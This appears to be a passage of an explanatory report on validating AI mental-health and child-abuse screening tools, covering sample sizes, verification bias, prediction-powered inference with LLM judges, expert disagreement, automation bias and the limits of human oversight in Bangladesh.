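The last column gives averages. A team that reviews 2,900 people will find 29 cases on average but could easily find 24. To have a 90% chance of finding at least 29, it would have to review about 3,600. The table also assumes that the tool misses no cases. If it misses one, the team needs 46 true cases, not 29, to show a sensitivity of 90%.

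Recruiting known patients from a clinic would produce cases much faster, but it would bring back the spectrum bias described earlier, because clinic patients tend to be the obvious cases.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answers. If something never happens in n tries, its true rate is probably below 3/n, again with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ 2.996/n. With 29 true cases and no misses, the miss rate is therefore probably below about 10%. To bound the miss rate, n has to be the number of true cases, not the number of people reviewed.

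### Six cases in 600 conversations

Slingshot AI makes Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. When a user mentions suicide or self-harm, Ash is supposed to offer crisis resources such as a hotline number. A separate classifier also checks the user's messages and displays a banner with similar help.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 real conversations, picked at random from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A language model acting as a judge read each conversation four times, looking for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the judge had flagged and the classifier had missed. In September, one flag in four readings was enough to send a conversation for review. This produced more false alarms than the reviewers could keep up with, so in December the team required three flags.

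| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Classifier had also detected | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Psychologists confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 |
| User got no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

All three failures involved self-injury without suicidal intent. The paper reports them as 3 of 800 flagged conversations, or 0.38%. But the 800 include 264 conversations in which the psychologists found no risk, and 456 that they didn't review because the classifier had already detected them. The three failures are 3.8% of the remaining 80, in which the psychologists confirmed risk.

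None of this could reveal cases the judge had missed, so the team drew another 600 conversations at random from the full 20,000. Clinicians read them without seeing the judge's or the classifier's decisions and found six with suicidal or self-harm content. The judge had flagged all six, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in each.

The judge's measured sensitivity was therefore 100%, with a 95% interval from 54.1% to 100%. The interval is two-sided, so it starts lower than the 61% in the first table. The same six cases are the only direct evidence of how often the whole system responds when a user is at risk.

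The abstract gives a much more reassuring failure rate because it counts all conversations, and in most of them there was nothing to miss. No failure occurred in 600 conversations, so the rule of three puts the rate below 3/600, or 0.5%. If 1% of conversations contain a risk, a failure rate of 0.5% means that the system misses half of them, or 100 of about 200 people in 20,000 conversations. At that rate of risk, a chatbot that never offered crisis resources would have a failure rate of only 1%.

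Stamatis and colleagues also estimate that the 20,000 conversations contained between 3 and 5.5 failures. They get the higher number by dividing the three known failures by 0.541, the lowest plausible sensitivity of the judge. This assumes that the judge detects conversations Ash mishandled as reliably as it detects risky conversations in general. It may well be less reliable, because a hint too subtle for Ash could also be too subtle for another language model.

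Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and a fifth has received research funding from it. The transcripts are private, for good reason, so outsiders can't check the clinicians' labels. The paper acknowledges that a sample of 600 could miss rare kinds of failure, and that users who share their data may differ from those who don't.

Even so, the audit contains cases that a synthetic test would probably have left out. One user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for suicidal thoughts or self-harm scars and colours for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier didn't flag the messages, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources.

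### Experts have to check unflagged people too

If experts check only the people a tool has flagged, where most of the true cases should be, their labels give a good estimate of PPV but almost no information about sensitivity, because every case the tool missed is among the people nobody checked. This distortion is called verification bias. The Escape checklist study described earlier was open to this bias because it checked so few children.

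The remedy is to also check a random sample of unflagged people and weight each person by the inverse of the sampling rate. Suppose a tool screens 10,000 children and flags 300. Experts assess all 300 and find 60 true cases. They also assess a random 485 of the 9,700 unflagged children, or one in 20, and find two more cases, each of which counts as 20.

| | Children | Assessed | Cases found | Each child stands for | Estimated cases |
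|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 300 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 9,700 | 485 | 2 | 20 | 40 |

The estimated sensitivity is 60/(60 + 40), or 60%. A team that simply pooled the assessed children would have calculated 60/62, or 97%.

Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) developed this design for software that searches health records. Their paper, *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, gives formulas for its uncertainty. In the example, the 95% interval for sensitivity is wide, from 28% to 85%, because the estimate of 40 missed cases is based on only two children. If the experts assessed four times as many unflagged children and found eight cases, the interval would narrow to between 45% and 74%.

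Even if all 485 assessments found no missed cases, up to 71 cases could remain among the 9,700 unflagged children, according to the exact bound that Tang and colleagues give for this situation. Sensitivity could then be as low as 60/131, or 46%.

A team can learn more from the same number of reviews if it knows where misses are likely. Tang and colleagues suggest reviewing a pilot sample, then sampling more heavily from the risk groups that appear to have more misses. In their simulations, this helped when missed cases were concentrated in certain groups but did little when the risk score was a poor guide.

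*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) applies a similar idea to software that answers questions about heart disease. The study used one language model to check each claim in an answer, and a stronger one to recheck a sample of 300 claims that the first had marked as supported. The models agreed on 289 claims and disagreed on 11. A clinical expert then reviewed all 11 disputed claims and a random 89 of the others, without seeing either model's verdict. Each of those 89 therefore represents about three of the claims the models agreed on.

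Even if an abuse-screening team samples mostly children who score just below the cutoff, it still has to sample some of the lowest scorers, since a cheerful child who hides abuse may be among them. If children with low scores have no chance of selection, no weighting can account for the cases among them.

Researchers sometimes have to work with old data in which clinicians chose whom to examine. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025), a tutorial, treats the unexamined people's true status as missing data. Standard corrections work if the choice depended only on the tool's result and other recorded facts, such as age or symptoms. They can be wrong if a doctor examined a child because of something nobody recorded, such as the look on her face. Random sampling avoids the problem because the team knows each person's chance of selection.

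### Letting a machine label the rest

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a few expert labels to correct a large number of machine labels. The machine labels every case, and experts label a small random subset. With N cases that only the machine has labelled and n cases that both have labelled, the PPI estimate is

(average machine label on the N cases) + (average of expert label minus machine label on the n cases)

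The second part corrects the first. If the machine flags 5 too many people in every 100, the first average rises by 5 percentage points and the correction falls by 5, so the errors cancel out on average. The result is unbiased however inaccurate the machine is, provided both groups of cases come from the same population.

Suppose a helpline wants to know what share of its conversations involve suicidal thoughts. A machine judge flags 6% of 10,000 conversations. Experts read another 500, chosen at random from the same source, and find 20 true cases (4%). The judge flags 32 of those 500 (6.4%), including 18 of the 20 true cases and 14 others. The correction is 4% − 6.4% = −2.4 points, so the prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimate is 6% − 2.4 points = 3.6%. This is slightly lower than the experts' 4% because the judge happened to flag a slightly larger share of the 500 conversations than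 of the 10,000.

A later version, PPI++, multiplies the machine labels by a weight, λ, that depends on how closely they follow the expert labels. Setting λ to 0 ignores the machine labels, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. Here the best value is about 0.53.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels only | 4.0% | ±1.7 points |
| PPI | 3.6% | ±1.6 points |
| PPI++ | 3.8% | ±1.3 points |

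To estimate sensitivity, a team can estimate the share of people who are true cases and the share who are both true cases and flagged by the tool, then divide the second by the first. The machine judge should not be the tool under test, because the tool's own labels won't help find the people it missed.

The inventors of PPI++ wrote that it would always improve on expert labels alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, showed that this holds only when there are many expert labels. The method has to estimate λ from those same labels, and with few of them the estimate can be so poor that it does more harm than good. If both kinds of label follow a bell curve, PPI++ helps only when the correlation between them is above

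1 / √(n − 2)

The required value is 0.24 for 20 expert labels and 0.14 for 50, which many machine judges could reach. A safer version of the method chooses λ on one half of the labels and applies it to the other half. For that version, the required values are 0.35 for 20 labels and 0.21 for 50.

The simpler version also understates the uncertainty in its estimates. Its standard confidence intervals are always narrower than those from expert labels alone, even when its error is larger. In a test with 20 labels on protein data where the correlation was 0.81, its intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than the safer version's.

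The bell-curve rule is too optimistic for rare conditions with yes-or-no labels. At 1% prevalence, a random sample of 20 expert labels has an 82% chance of including no true cases. If it includes none, it can't show whether the machine can recognise one.

### How much expert work does the machine save?

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning a study. When machine labels are plentiful, PPI++ reduces the number of expert labels needed by a fraction of about R², the square of the correlation between expert and machine labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) finds the same relationship when comparing translation systems.

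For yes-or-no labels, R² can be calculated from the prevalence and the machine judge's sensitivity and specificity. The table applies Chen and colleagues' formulas to the task of estimating a condition's prevalence with a machine judge that has 90% sensitivity.

| Prevalence | Judge's specificity | Expert labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 67% |
| 1% | 95% | 13% |
| 1% | 99% | 42% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 81% |

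A judge can save two-thirds of the expert labeling when cases are common but very little when they are rare, because most of its flags are then false alarms. Unweighted PPI would be a mistake in the second row, where its variance is almost five times that of using expert labels alone.

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion based on cost. If the machine's average squared error is larger than the variance of the expert labels, the paper's unweighted method should use only expert labels. The second row meets this condition, with an error of 0.051 and a variance of 0.0099.

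When the AI judge is good enough, one recommended approach is to send a case to an expert more often if the judge is likely to be wrong about it. Dividing each correction by the probability of selecting that case keeps the estimate unbiased. This can save a lot of money when some cases are much harder than others, but it relies on knowing where the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge is confident that a guarded child is fine, so she is given a 1% chance of expert review. If an expert does review her case and finds abuse, that correction counts 100 times, and the estimate jumps. The method is still right on average over many studies, but the estimate from any single study could be far off.

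### Judges with known error rates

A safety team may want a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a chatbot mishandles fewer than 5% of crisis messages. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this. It uses expert labels to measure the machine judge's sensitivity to failures, which they call the true positive rate (TPR), and its false positive rate (FPR), which is 1 minus its specificity. If the chatbot's true failure rate is R, the judge will flag a share of responses equal to

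FPR + (TPR − FPR) × R

Suppose experts label 200 responses and find 10 failures. The judge flags 8 of those 10 and 19 of the 190 good responses, so its TPR is 0.8 and its FPR is 0.1. If the chatbot failed 5% of the time, the judge would flag 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 13.5% of responses.

A flag rate below 13.5% isn't enough for the team to certify the chatbot, because the two rates are only estimates. Allowing for their uncertainty, the formula from Feng and colleagues sets the limit at 9.9% for a run of 10,000 responses. But the judge's false alarms alone would make it flag about 10%, so even a chatbot that never failed would probably not pass. The team needs a better judge or more expert labels. Running the judge on more responses would hardly help, because about nine-tenths of the uncertainty comes from measuring the FPR on only 190 good responses.

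In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, Feng and colleagues found a large gap between tests that used estimates of the judge's error rates and ideal tests that used the exact rates. Versions of PPI also detected safe systems more often than their method did. They argue that their method is still useful because it shows a developer what is wrong with a judge.

A related method accepts some bias in exchange for a steadier estimate when expert labels are scarce. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) keep the judge's estimated error rates within a plausible range, which they also calculate from the expert labels. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they also grouped cases by the judge's confidence. That improvement is useful for routine monitoring. For a claim that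 a tool misses few abused children, however, an unbiased estimate with a wide interval is probably safer than a steadier one that could be wrong in an unknown direction.

### Expert labels don't make invented cases real

All of these methods correct a machine's labels on real cases. They don't correct for cases that are themselves invented.

Mixing real and synthetic conversations can bias the PPI estimate. In the helpline example, suppose the 500 conversations with expert labels are real, but a language model wrote the other 10,000, and the judge flags 25% of those. The correction is still −2.4 points, because it depends only on the real conversations. The PPI estimate becomes 25% − 2.4% = 22.6%, although the experts found suicidal thoughts in only 4% of real conversations. In general, the estimate is off by the difference between the judge's flag rates on synthetic and real cases. PPI++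 would multiply this error by λ, which reduces it but doesn't remove it.

If all the cases are synthetic, the calculation gives an unbiased estimate only for the generator's output. Psychiatrists could relabel all 500 of Koli and Jely's generated children, and might well correct some labels that don't fit the answers, but relabeling wouldn't make each kind of child as common in the test set as in a real school.

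A developer who has real cases but few labels is in a much better position than one who has only synthetic data. If 10,000 children had filled in the questionnaires, a few hundred expert assessments and a good machine judge could yield an estimate of the system's performance on real cases, with a valid margin of error.

### When experts disagree or miss the same cases

Tang and colleagues assume that the expert is always right. In mental health, experts often can't agree with one another.

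In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders. They trained together for 90 minutes, then scored each response on eight qualities, including the severity of potential harm. Their agreement on each quality, measured by the intraclass correlation (1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum. Responses about suicide were among the most disputed, just behind those about hallucinations.

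Much of the disagreement was consistent. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 out of 5 for making the chatbot's limits clear, because they didn't explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI. Another was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The average of their scores reflects neither psychiatrist's view. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists applied different clinical philosophies, and that more raters wouldn't solve the problem.

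The study may overstate how unreliable expert labels are for screening. Agreement scores fall when the items are much alike, and many of these responses got similar marks. The paper also describes 5 as the best score on every scale but elsewhere treats high harm scores as meaning more harm, so it is unclear how the strictest psychiatrist judged the danger. Most importantly, the psychiatrists rated the quality of answers. In the Ash audit, reviewers instead decided whether a conversation mentioned suicide or self-injury and whether the user got crisis resources, and they agreed 97% of the time. Belli and colleagues say that narrower questions, arranged as a flowchart, helped clinicians and the machine judge agree. A team can therefore improve its labels by asking specific questions, although some, such as "Was this child abused?", are still hard to answer.

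Careful experts also miss errors. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI-written medical notes, cites a company's preprint in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. Some of the automated reviewer's extra findings could be false alarms, but the clinicians probably missed many errors.

Small error rates among experts can badly distort the measured sensitivity of a tool. Let v be the share of experts' "yes" labels that are correct. If the experts and the tool make unrelated mistakes, then

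measured sensitivity = v × true sensitivity + (1 − v) × false alarm rate

Suppose experts recognise 90% of true cases and wrongly label 1% of other people as cases. At 1% prevalence, 10,000 people include 100 true cases. The experts label 90 of these correctly, along with 99 people who are not cases, so v, the share of labelled cases that are true, is 90/189, or 48%. A tool that catches 90% of true cases and has a false alarm rate of 5% would then have a measured sensitivity of 45%. At 20% prevalence, with the same experts, its measured sensitivity would be 86%.

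A developer could calculate the true sensitivity by correcting for the experts' own error rates, but Bailhache and colleagues found that nobody has established those rates for child abuse.

If the experts and the tool tend to miss the same people, the tool's measured sensitivity will be too high. Imagine 100 abused children, 50 of whom hide it so well that neither the experts nor the tool suspect anything. The experts label the other 50 as cases, and the tool flags 45 of them. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but its true sensitivity is 45%. Having the experts assess a random sample of unflagged children wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would label any hidden cases in the sample as not abused.

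## Can human oversight make up for missing validation when experts are few?

Human review can remove many of a screening tool's false alarms, but reviewers who see only flagged children can't find the ones the tool missed. Reviewers also tend to accept wrong advice, and Bangladesh has very few specialists to do the reviewing. Developers who can't validate a tool still often reply that it only advises and a person makes the decision. Koli and Jely, for example, describe ShishuRaksha AI as decision support, and its reports end with a disclaimer that it doesn't diagnose.

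### What a reviewer needs

A person can correct a tool's mistake only if she can recognise it, has time to look for it, has information the tool lacks, and is free to overrule the result.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the Allegheny County child welfare hotline during a period when a technical fault made the county's model display wrong risk scores for some reports. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They knew what the caller had alleged, which the model didn't take into account.

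A school counsellor who knows the child may have a similar advantage. A psychiatrist in Dhaka who reads the tool's report has only the material the tool used, so she would have to interview the child to check a flag properly, which takes much longer than reading a score.

A counsellor may also be formally allowed to overrule the tool but afraid to do it. People will blame her if she dismisses a flag and the child turns out to be abused, but nobody will blame her for forwarding every flag. ShishuRaksha AI adds to this pressure by attaching a referral to each risk tier, with a 24-hour deadline for referrals to the child helpline.

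### How many specialists are there?

According to Koli and Jely, Bangladesh has 1.17 mental health professionals per 100,000 people and six child psychiatrists. The health minister repeated the first figure in Parliament in July 2026 (Dhaka Tribune, *Health Minister*, 2026). The latest global survey, WHO's *Mental Health Atlas 2024* (2025), can't be used to check either figure. Bangladesh took part, but the atlas gives workforce figures only for groups of countries.

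| Income group | Workers for adults, per 100,000 people (median) | Workers for children and adolescents, per 100,000 people (median) |
|---|---|---|
| High | 67.2 | 4.56 |
| Upper-middle | 19.3 | 2.14 |
| Lower-middle | 2.4 | 0.12 |
| Low | 1.1 | 0.05 |

Bangladesh is a lower-middle-income country, so 1.17 is about half the median for its group. An older count gives a similar total of about 0.9 per 100,000 people. *Baseline situational analysis in Bangladesh, Jordan, Paraguay, the Philippines, Ukraine, and Zimbabwe*, using data from 2019 and 2020, lists 250 psychiatrists, 565 psychologists and 700 psychiatric nurses in Bangladesh. Newer counts of psychiatrists are higher but differ. The minister spoke of about 350 in the public sector, while speakers at a 2025 meeting in Dhaka put the number at 465, according to The Financial Express' *Bangladesh has only 465 psychiatrists for 40 million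 patients, roundtable told* (2025).

The figure of six child psychiatrists is harder to check because none of these other counts lists them separately. Six would be very low even for a lower-middle-income country. At the atlas's median for such countries, 0.03 per 100,000 people, a country of Bangladesh's size would have about 49.

Other countries have similar shortages. WHO estimates that Nepal has around 147 psychiatrists, and *Nepal’s mental health system from public health perspective* reports that five specialise in children. Mozambique has fewer than 500 mental health specialists of any kind for more than 18 million children and adolescents, and its first child psychiatrist trained only in 2021 (*The science of child and adolescent mental health in Mozambique*).

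National averages also don't show where specialists work. Bangladesh's specialist mental hospitals serve people in or near Dhaka and offer no follow-up in the community, according to WHO's *Prevention and management of mental health conditions in Bangladesh*. The one rural clinic visited for the 2019–20 analysis had no psychiatrist, psychologist or psychiatric nurse.

### The work created by 100,000 children

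Suppose Bangladesh screened 100,000 children, 5% of whom had abuse-related trauma, and the tool matched the stand-in models' sensitivity of 0.707 and specificity of 0.878 on synthetic cases. It would flag about 15,100 children, about 11,600 of them wrongly, and miss about 1,465 true cases.

If the six child psychiatrists reviewed every flag, each would need to see about 2,500 children. At an hour per child, this would take each psychiatrist about 63 forty-hour weeks. Those 100,000 children are only about one in 500 Bangladeshi children under 14.

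Koli and Jely intend the tool to send children to different places depending on their scores, so specialists would not see every flagged child. The error rates at the three cutoffs determine how many children would go to each place.

| Score | Where the child goes | Children sent | True cases among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | School counsellor | 5,460 | 520 (10%) |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | National child helpline | 3,200 | 730 (23%) |
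| 0.75 or more | One-Stop Crisis Centre | 6,465 | 2,285 (35%) |

School counsellors would have to find one true case among every ten or so children, which is the hardest sorting job of the three. The crisis centres, meant for the most urgent cases, would receive almost 4,200 children who don't have the condition. Even if psychiatrists saw only the crisis group, each would have to assess more than 1,000 children.

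Reviewing the flags would do some good. Suppose the reviewers correctly keep 90% of the true cases they see and dismiss 80% of the false alarms. The share of referred children who are true cases would rise from 23% to 58%. But the sensitivity of the whole process is

tool's sensitivity × reviewers' sensitivity

which here is 0.707 × 0.9, or 64%. Adding human reviewers has lowered it from 71%, because they dismiss some true cases and add none.

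Nobody would review the other 84,900 children, and about one in 58 of them would be a missed case. A teacher who was worried about one of these children might stop worrying after seeing the low score.

### Doctors who get wrong advice

The calculation above assumes that reviewers judge each child independently, but people tend to follow a computer's recommendation even when they have reason to doubt it. Psychologists call this automation bias.

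*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. They should have been well prepared to resist faulty AI advice, because they had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) along with their usual references. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

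*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for naming the right diagnosis first. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

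These averages appear to include the three cases with no planted errors. If they do, and if the flawed advice harmed diagnostic reasoning only in the cases with planted errors, it lowered diagnostic reasoning scores on those cases by about 28 points.

However, the trial had no group without AI. Some of the gap may exist because correct advice helped the control group, so the trial can't establish that flawed advice made doctors perform worse than they would have alone.

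A larger American experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), compared clinicians' diagnoses with and without AI. The 457 hospital clinicians were given written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, while predictions from an ordinary model raised it by only 2.9 points.

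Less experienced reviewers may be even more vulnerable. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into standard categories with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Of the last 40 suggestions, 12 were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
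|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups did equally well. A school that checked its counsellors' work only on correctly scored children could therefore miss how much worse the counsellors do when the tool is wrong.

All three experiments used planted errors and readers who knew they were in a study, so the effect could be larger or smaller in daily work. In the Pakistani trial, half the recommendations shown to the affected group were wrong, which gave attentive doctors several chances to become suspicious. The doctors also had about 12 minutes per case and years of medical training. Few school counsellors in Bangladesh would have that training, or a reference book they could use to check whether a child has been abused.

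### Do explanations help people catch errors?

ShishuRaksha AI explains every score, on the theory that people can spot a bad result if they see how the tool reached it. The experimental evidence for this theory is weak.

With each prediction, Jabbour and colleagues showed half of their clinicians an explanation that highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. With the biased model, accuracy fell by 9.1 points among clinicians who saw explanations and by 11.3 points among those who did not. The difference could be due to chance (95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better with explanations).

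Highlighted X-rays are hard to interpret, and a list of weights might work better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some saw the formula's inputs and weights, while others saw only its answer.

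People who saw a short formula were better at predicting its answers. But people who saw the weights were worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, such as a badly wrong price for an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected information overload. Pricing an apartment is very different from judging a child's safety, but the experiment suggests that understanding how a tool works doesn't ensure that people will notice when it is wrong.

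The claim that ShishuRaksha AI is auditable treats reviewing its design and checking individual results as the same task. Being able to read and change the four channel weights helps with design review and could be useful to an expert committee, though the committee would have no data showing which weights are better. A school counsellor, however, has to decide whether the result for one particular child is wrong, and the weights are the same for every child.

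She would see a chart of the factors that raised or lowered the score. In the earlier worked example, the total on the trauma questionnaire contributed most, followed by the composite risk score and the questionnaire channel as a whole. The questionnaire channel includes the trauma total, and the composite score is calculated partly from that channel. A counsellor could easily mistake these for three separate reasons to worry, although all three draw on the same answers.

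The chart also lists the facial channel among the smallest contributors, although Koli and Jely had built no facial component. A reader who didn't know this might assume the software had examined the child's face and found nothing alarming.

The report could still help counsellors catch some errors. A counsellor who sees that one questionnaire produced most of the score can ask the child about those answers, and may find that the child misread a question or that someone typed in the wrong number. Writing the report in Bangla makes this check much easier. But the report doesn't help the counsellor judge whether the cutoff suits Bangladeshi children or whether dark shading in a drawing means anything, because a mistake about either would affect every report in the same way.

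### Trained lay workers

The most promising substitute for a specialist is someone with less training who has time to talk to the child. Mental health programmes call this task-sharing, where nurses, health assistants or lay counsellors do part of a specialist's work under supervision.

If each worker interviewed 15 flagged children a week for 48 weeks, about 21 full-time workers could see all 15,100 children in a year. If they took one case in ten to a psychiatrist, each of the six psychiatrists would have about 250 cases instead of 2,500. That is manageable, but covering every Bangladeshi child under 14 once would take around 10,000 such workers for a year.

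Studies in Nepal give some evidence that people without specialist training can do this kind of work. The counsellors Kohrt and colleagues trained for a week agreed closely in their ratings of depression. In *Accuracy of proactive case finding for mental disorders by community informants in Nepal* (2015), Jordans, Kohrt and colleagues tested a simpler method, in which ordinary community members used short illustrated descriptions to identify people who might need help. Of the people they identified, 64% had a mental disorder according to a clinical interview.

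Both studies concern mental disorders. An interviewer can ask about low mood without putting anyone in danger, but a clumsy question about abuse may frighten a child into silence, or the abuser may hear about it. Lay workers would need specific training to ask about abuse, and somebody would have to check that the training worked.

Bangladesh has training it can build on. The *Bangladesh National Mental Health Strategic Plan 2020 2030* (2023) describes how medical colleges and child development centres train community health workers, nurses and medical officers in screening, identification and counselling. The obvious candidates may be different in other countries. Zimbabwe had only 18 psychiatrists but 917 psychiatric nurses in the 2019–20 analysis.

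Training alone doesn't guarantee a working service. In WHO's atlas, 89% of lower-middle-income countries said primary care workers receive mental health training, and 86% said specialists help train and supervise them. None of these countries reported offering psychological treatment in more than three-quarters of its primary care centres. Supervision also takes time from the same few specialists, and without it a busy lay worker may rely on the score.

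### Specialists by video

According to WHO, Bangladesh plans to widen access to trained staff through videoconferencing and distance-learning courses by psychiatrists at its national institute. These could help a counsellor far from Dhaka with a difficult case, and a recorded course can reach many people at little extra cost.

Video calls save travel but don't shorten the interviews, so the six psychiatrists in the earlier example would still have 63 weeks of them. The child also needs somewhere private to talk, which rules out her home if the abuser lives there. Telehealth is least available where specialists are scarcest. In the atlas, 82% of high-income countries reported that telehealth services were available and in use, compared with 21% of low-income countries.

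### A second AI as checker

A second AI model could check the first one's results at almost no cost and without errors from fatigue. It could also review the cases of all 84,900 unflagged children, which no team of specialists could do.

If a second tool had the same sensitivity and specificity as the first, its mistakes were unrelated to the first tool's, and it rechecked every unflagged child, it would find about 1,036 of the 1,465 missed cases. It would also raise about 10,200 new false alarms, increasing the total number of flags from 15,100 to about 26,300.

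The weak point is the assumption that mistakes are unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Garg and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies built them.

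In abuse screening, two tools could fail together because they read the same answers. If a child hides the abuse in both her questionnaire and her written account, a second model has no new information. It would add most of the extra false alarms but find few of the children the first tool missed.

AI judges also need to be checked against human experts. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how well a judge agrees with experts when few expert ratings are available. A small random sample of cases can be misleading by chance. The method therefore draws 20 possible samples, measures how closely the judge agrees with other AI models on each, and picks the sample where this agreement is closest to its level across all the cases. Experts then rate only that sample.

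Across 15 datasets, Unell and colleagues' method reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with random sampling, and it needed 32.5% fewer expert ratings for the same accuracy. On one medical dataset it saved up to $1,042. Those savings are worthwhile for routine work, but the method relies on agreement among AI models to identify samples that represent the judge's agreement with people. If all the models overlook the same indirect expressions of distress, their agreement will not reveal the problem. The method also gives up the guarantee that a random sample is right on average, which makes it a poor choice when the main worry is a shared blind spot.

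### Random audits

Specialists could instead examine a random sample of the children the tool left unflagged. If they assessed 1,000, they would expect to find about 17 missed cases. Each of the six psychiatrists would have to do about 167 interviews, in addition to seeing the flagged children.

An audit like this can reveal that a tool is failing, which reviewing flags can't do. The estimate would be rough, for the reasons given in the previous section. The audit would protect very few children directly, since about 1,450 missed cases would remain outside the sample. Its value depends on whether someone has the power to change or withdraw the tool when the results are bad.

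### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and ignore, override or stop it. Under the same article, they should also stay aware of the danger of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

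These duties follow the same timetable as the Act's other rules for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's proposed postponement, they would start by December 2027 for most systems and by August 2028 for medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers most of what a reviewer needs, but it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Even if a company provides a clear display, a warning about automation bias and an override button, its users might still accept most of the wrong results. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and were completely free to ignore the AI. But the Act requires oversight in addition to accuracy and test data, so having a human reviewer doesn't excuse a developer from those requirements.

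*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies. Green argues that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them, and that the policies therefore make faulty tools look acceptable. He also argues that when a tool fails, the policies let its developer and the agency that bought it blame the front-line worker who was supposed to notice.

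The Allegheny study suggests that the first part of this argument does not always hold, because the hotline staff resisted many wrong scores. But they were experienced and had their own information, and a counsellor who has never met the child is in a much weaker position. The worry about blame applies strongly to ShishuRaksha AI, because its disclaimer would leave the counsellor responsible for a decision she may have no way to check.

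Green proposes that agencies should have to show that people can oversee a particular tool before adopting it. Invented cases are well suited to part of that test. A developer could plant errors in some of a set of reports, give the set to counsellors, and count how many errors they catch. The share caught would depend on the errors chosen, but if most counsellors forwarded a report whose score plainly contradicted the child's questionnaire, the developer could no longer rely on them as a safeguard.

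## How can real evidence be gathered, and when is deployment justified?

A developer can replace invented cases with real ones in stages. The early stages involve no children, and a bad result at any stage should end the project before the tool reaches more people. The amount of evidence needed depends on the use, because a wrongly ordered waiting list usually does less damage than a false assurance that a child is safe.

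### Before any child takes part

Koli and Jely suggest that Bangladeshi child psychologists score a sample of the synthetic cases. The psychologists should not see the generator's labels or the tool's scores. This takes little expert time and tests whether the generator's criteria for trauma resemble theirs. If the generator flipped 8% of the labels as a final step, even a psychologist who judged every child correctly would disagree with about 8% of the labels, so the team has to allow for this when setting its target for agreement.

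The team should discard the test set if the psychologists disagree widely with the labels or with one another. Agreement may only mean that the psychologists share the beliefs of the generator's author.

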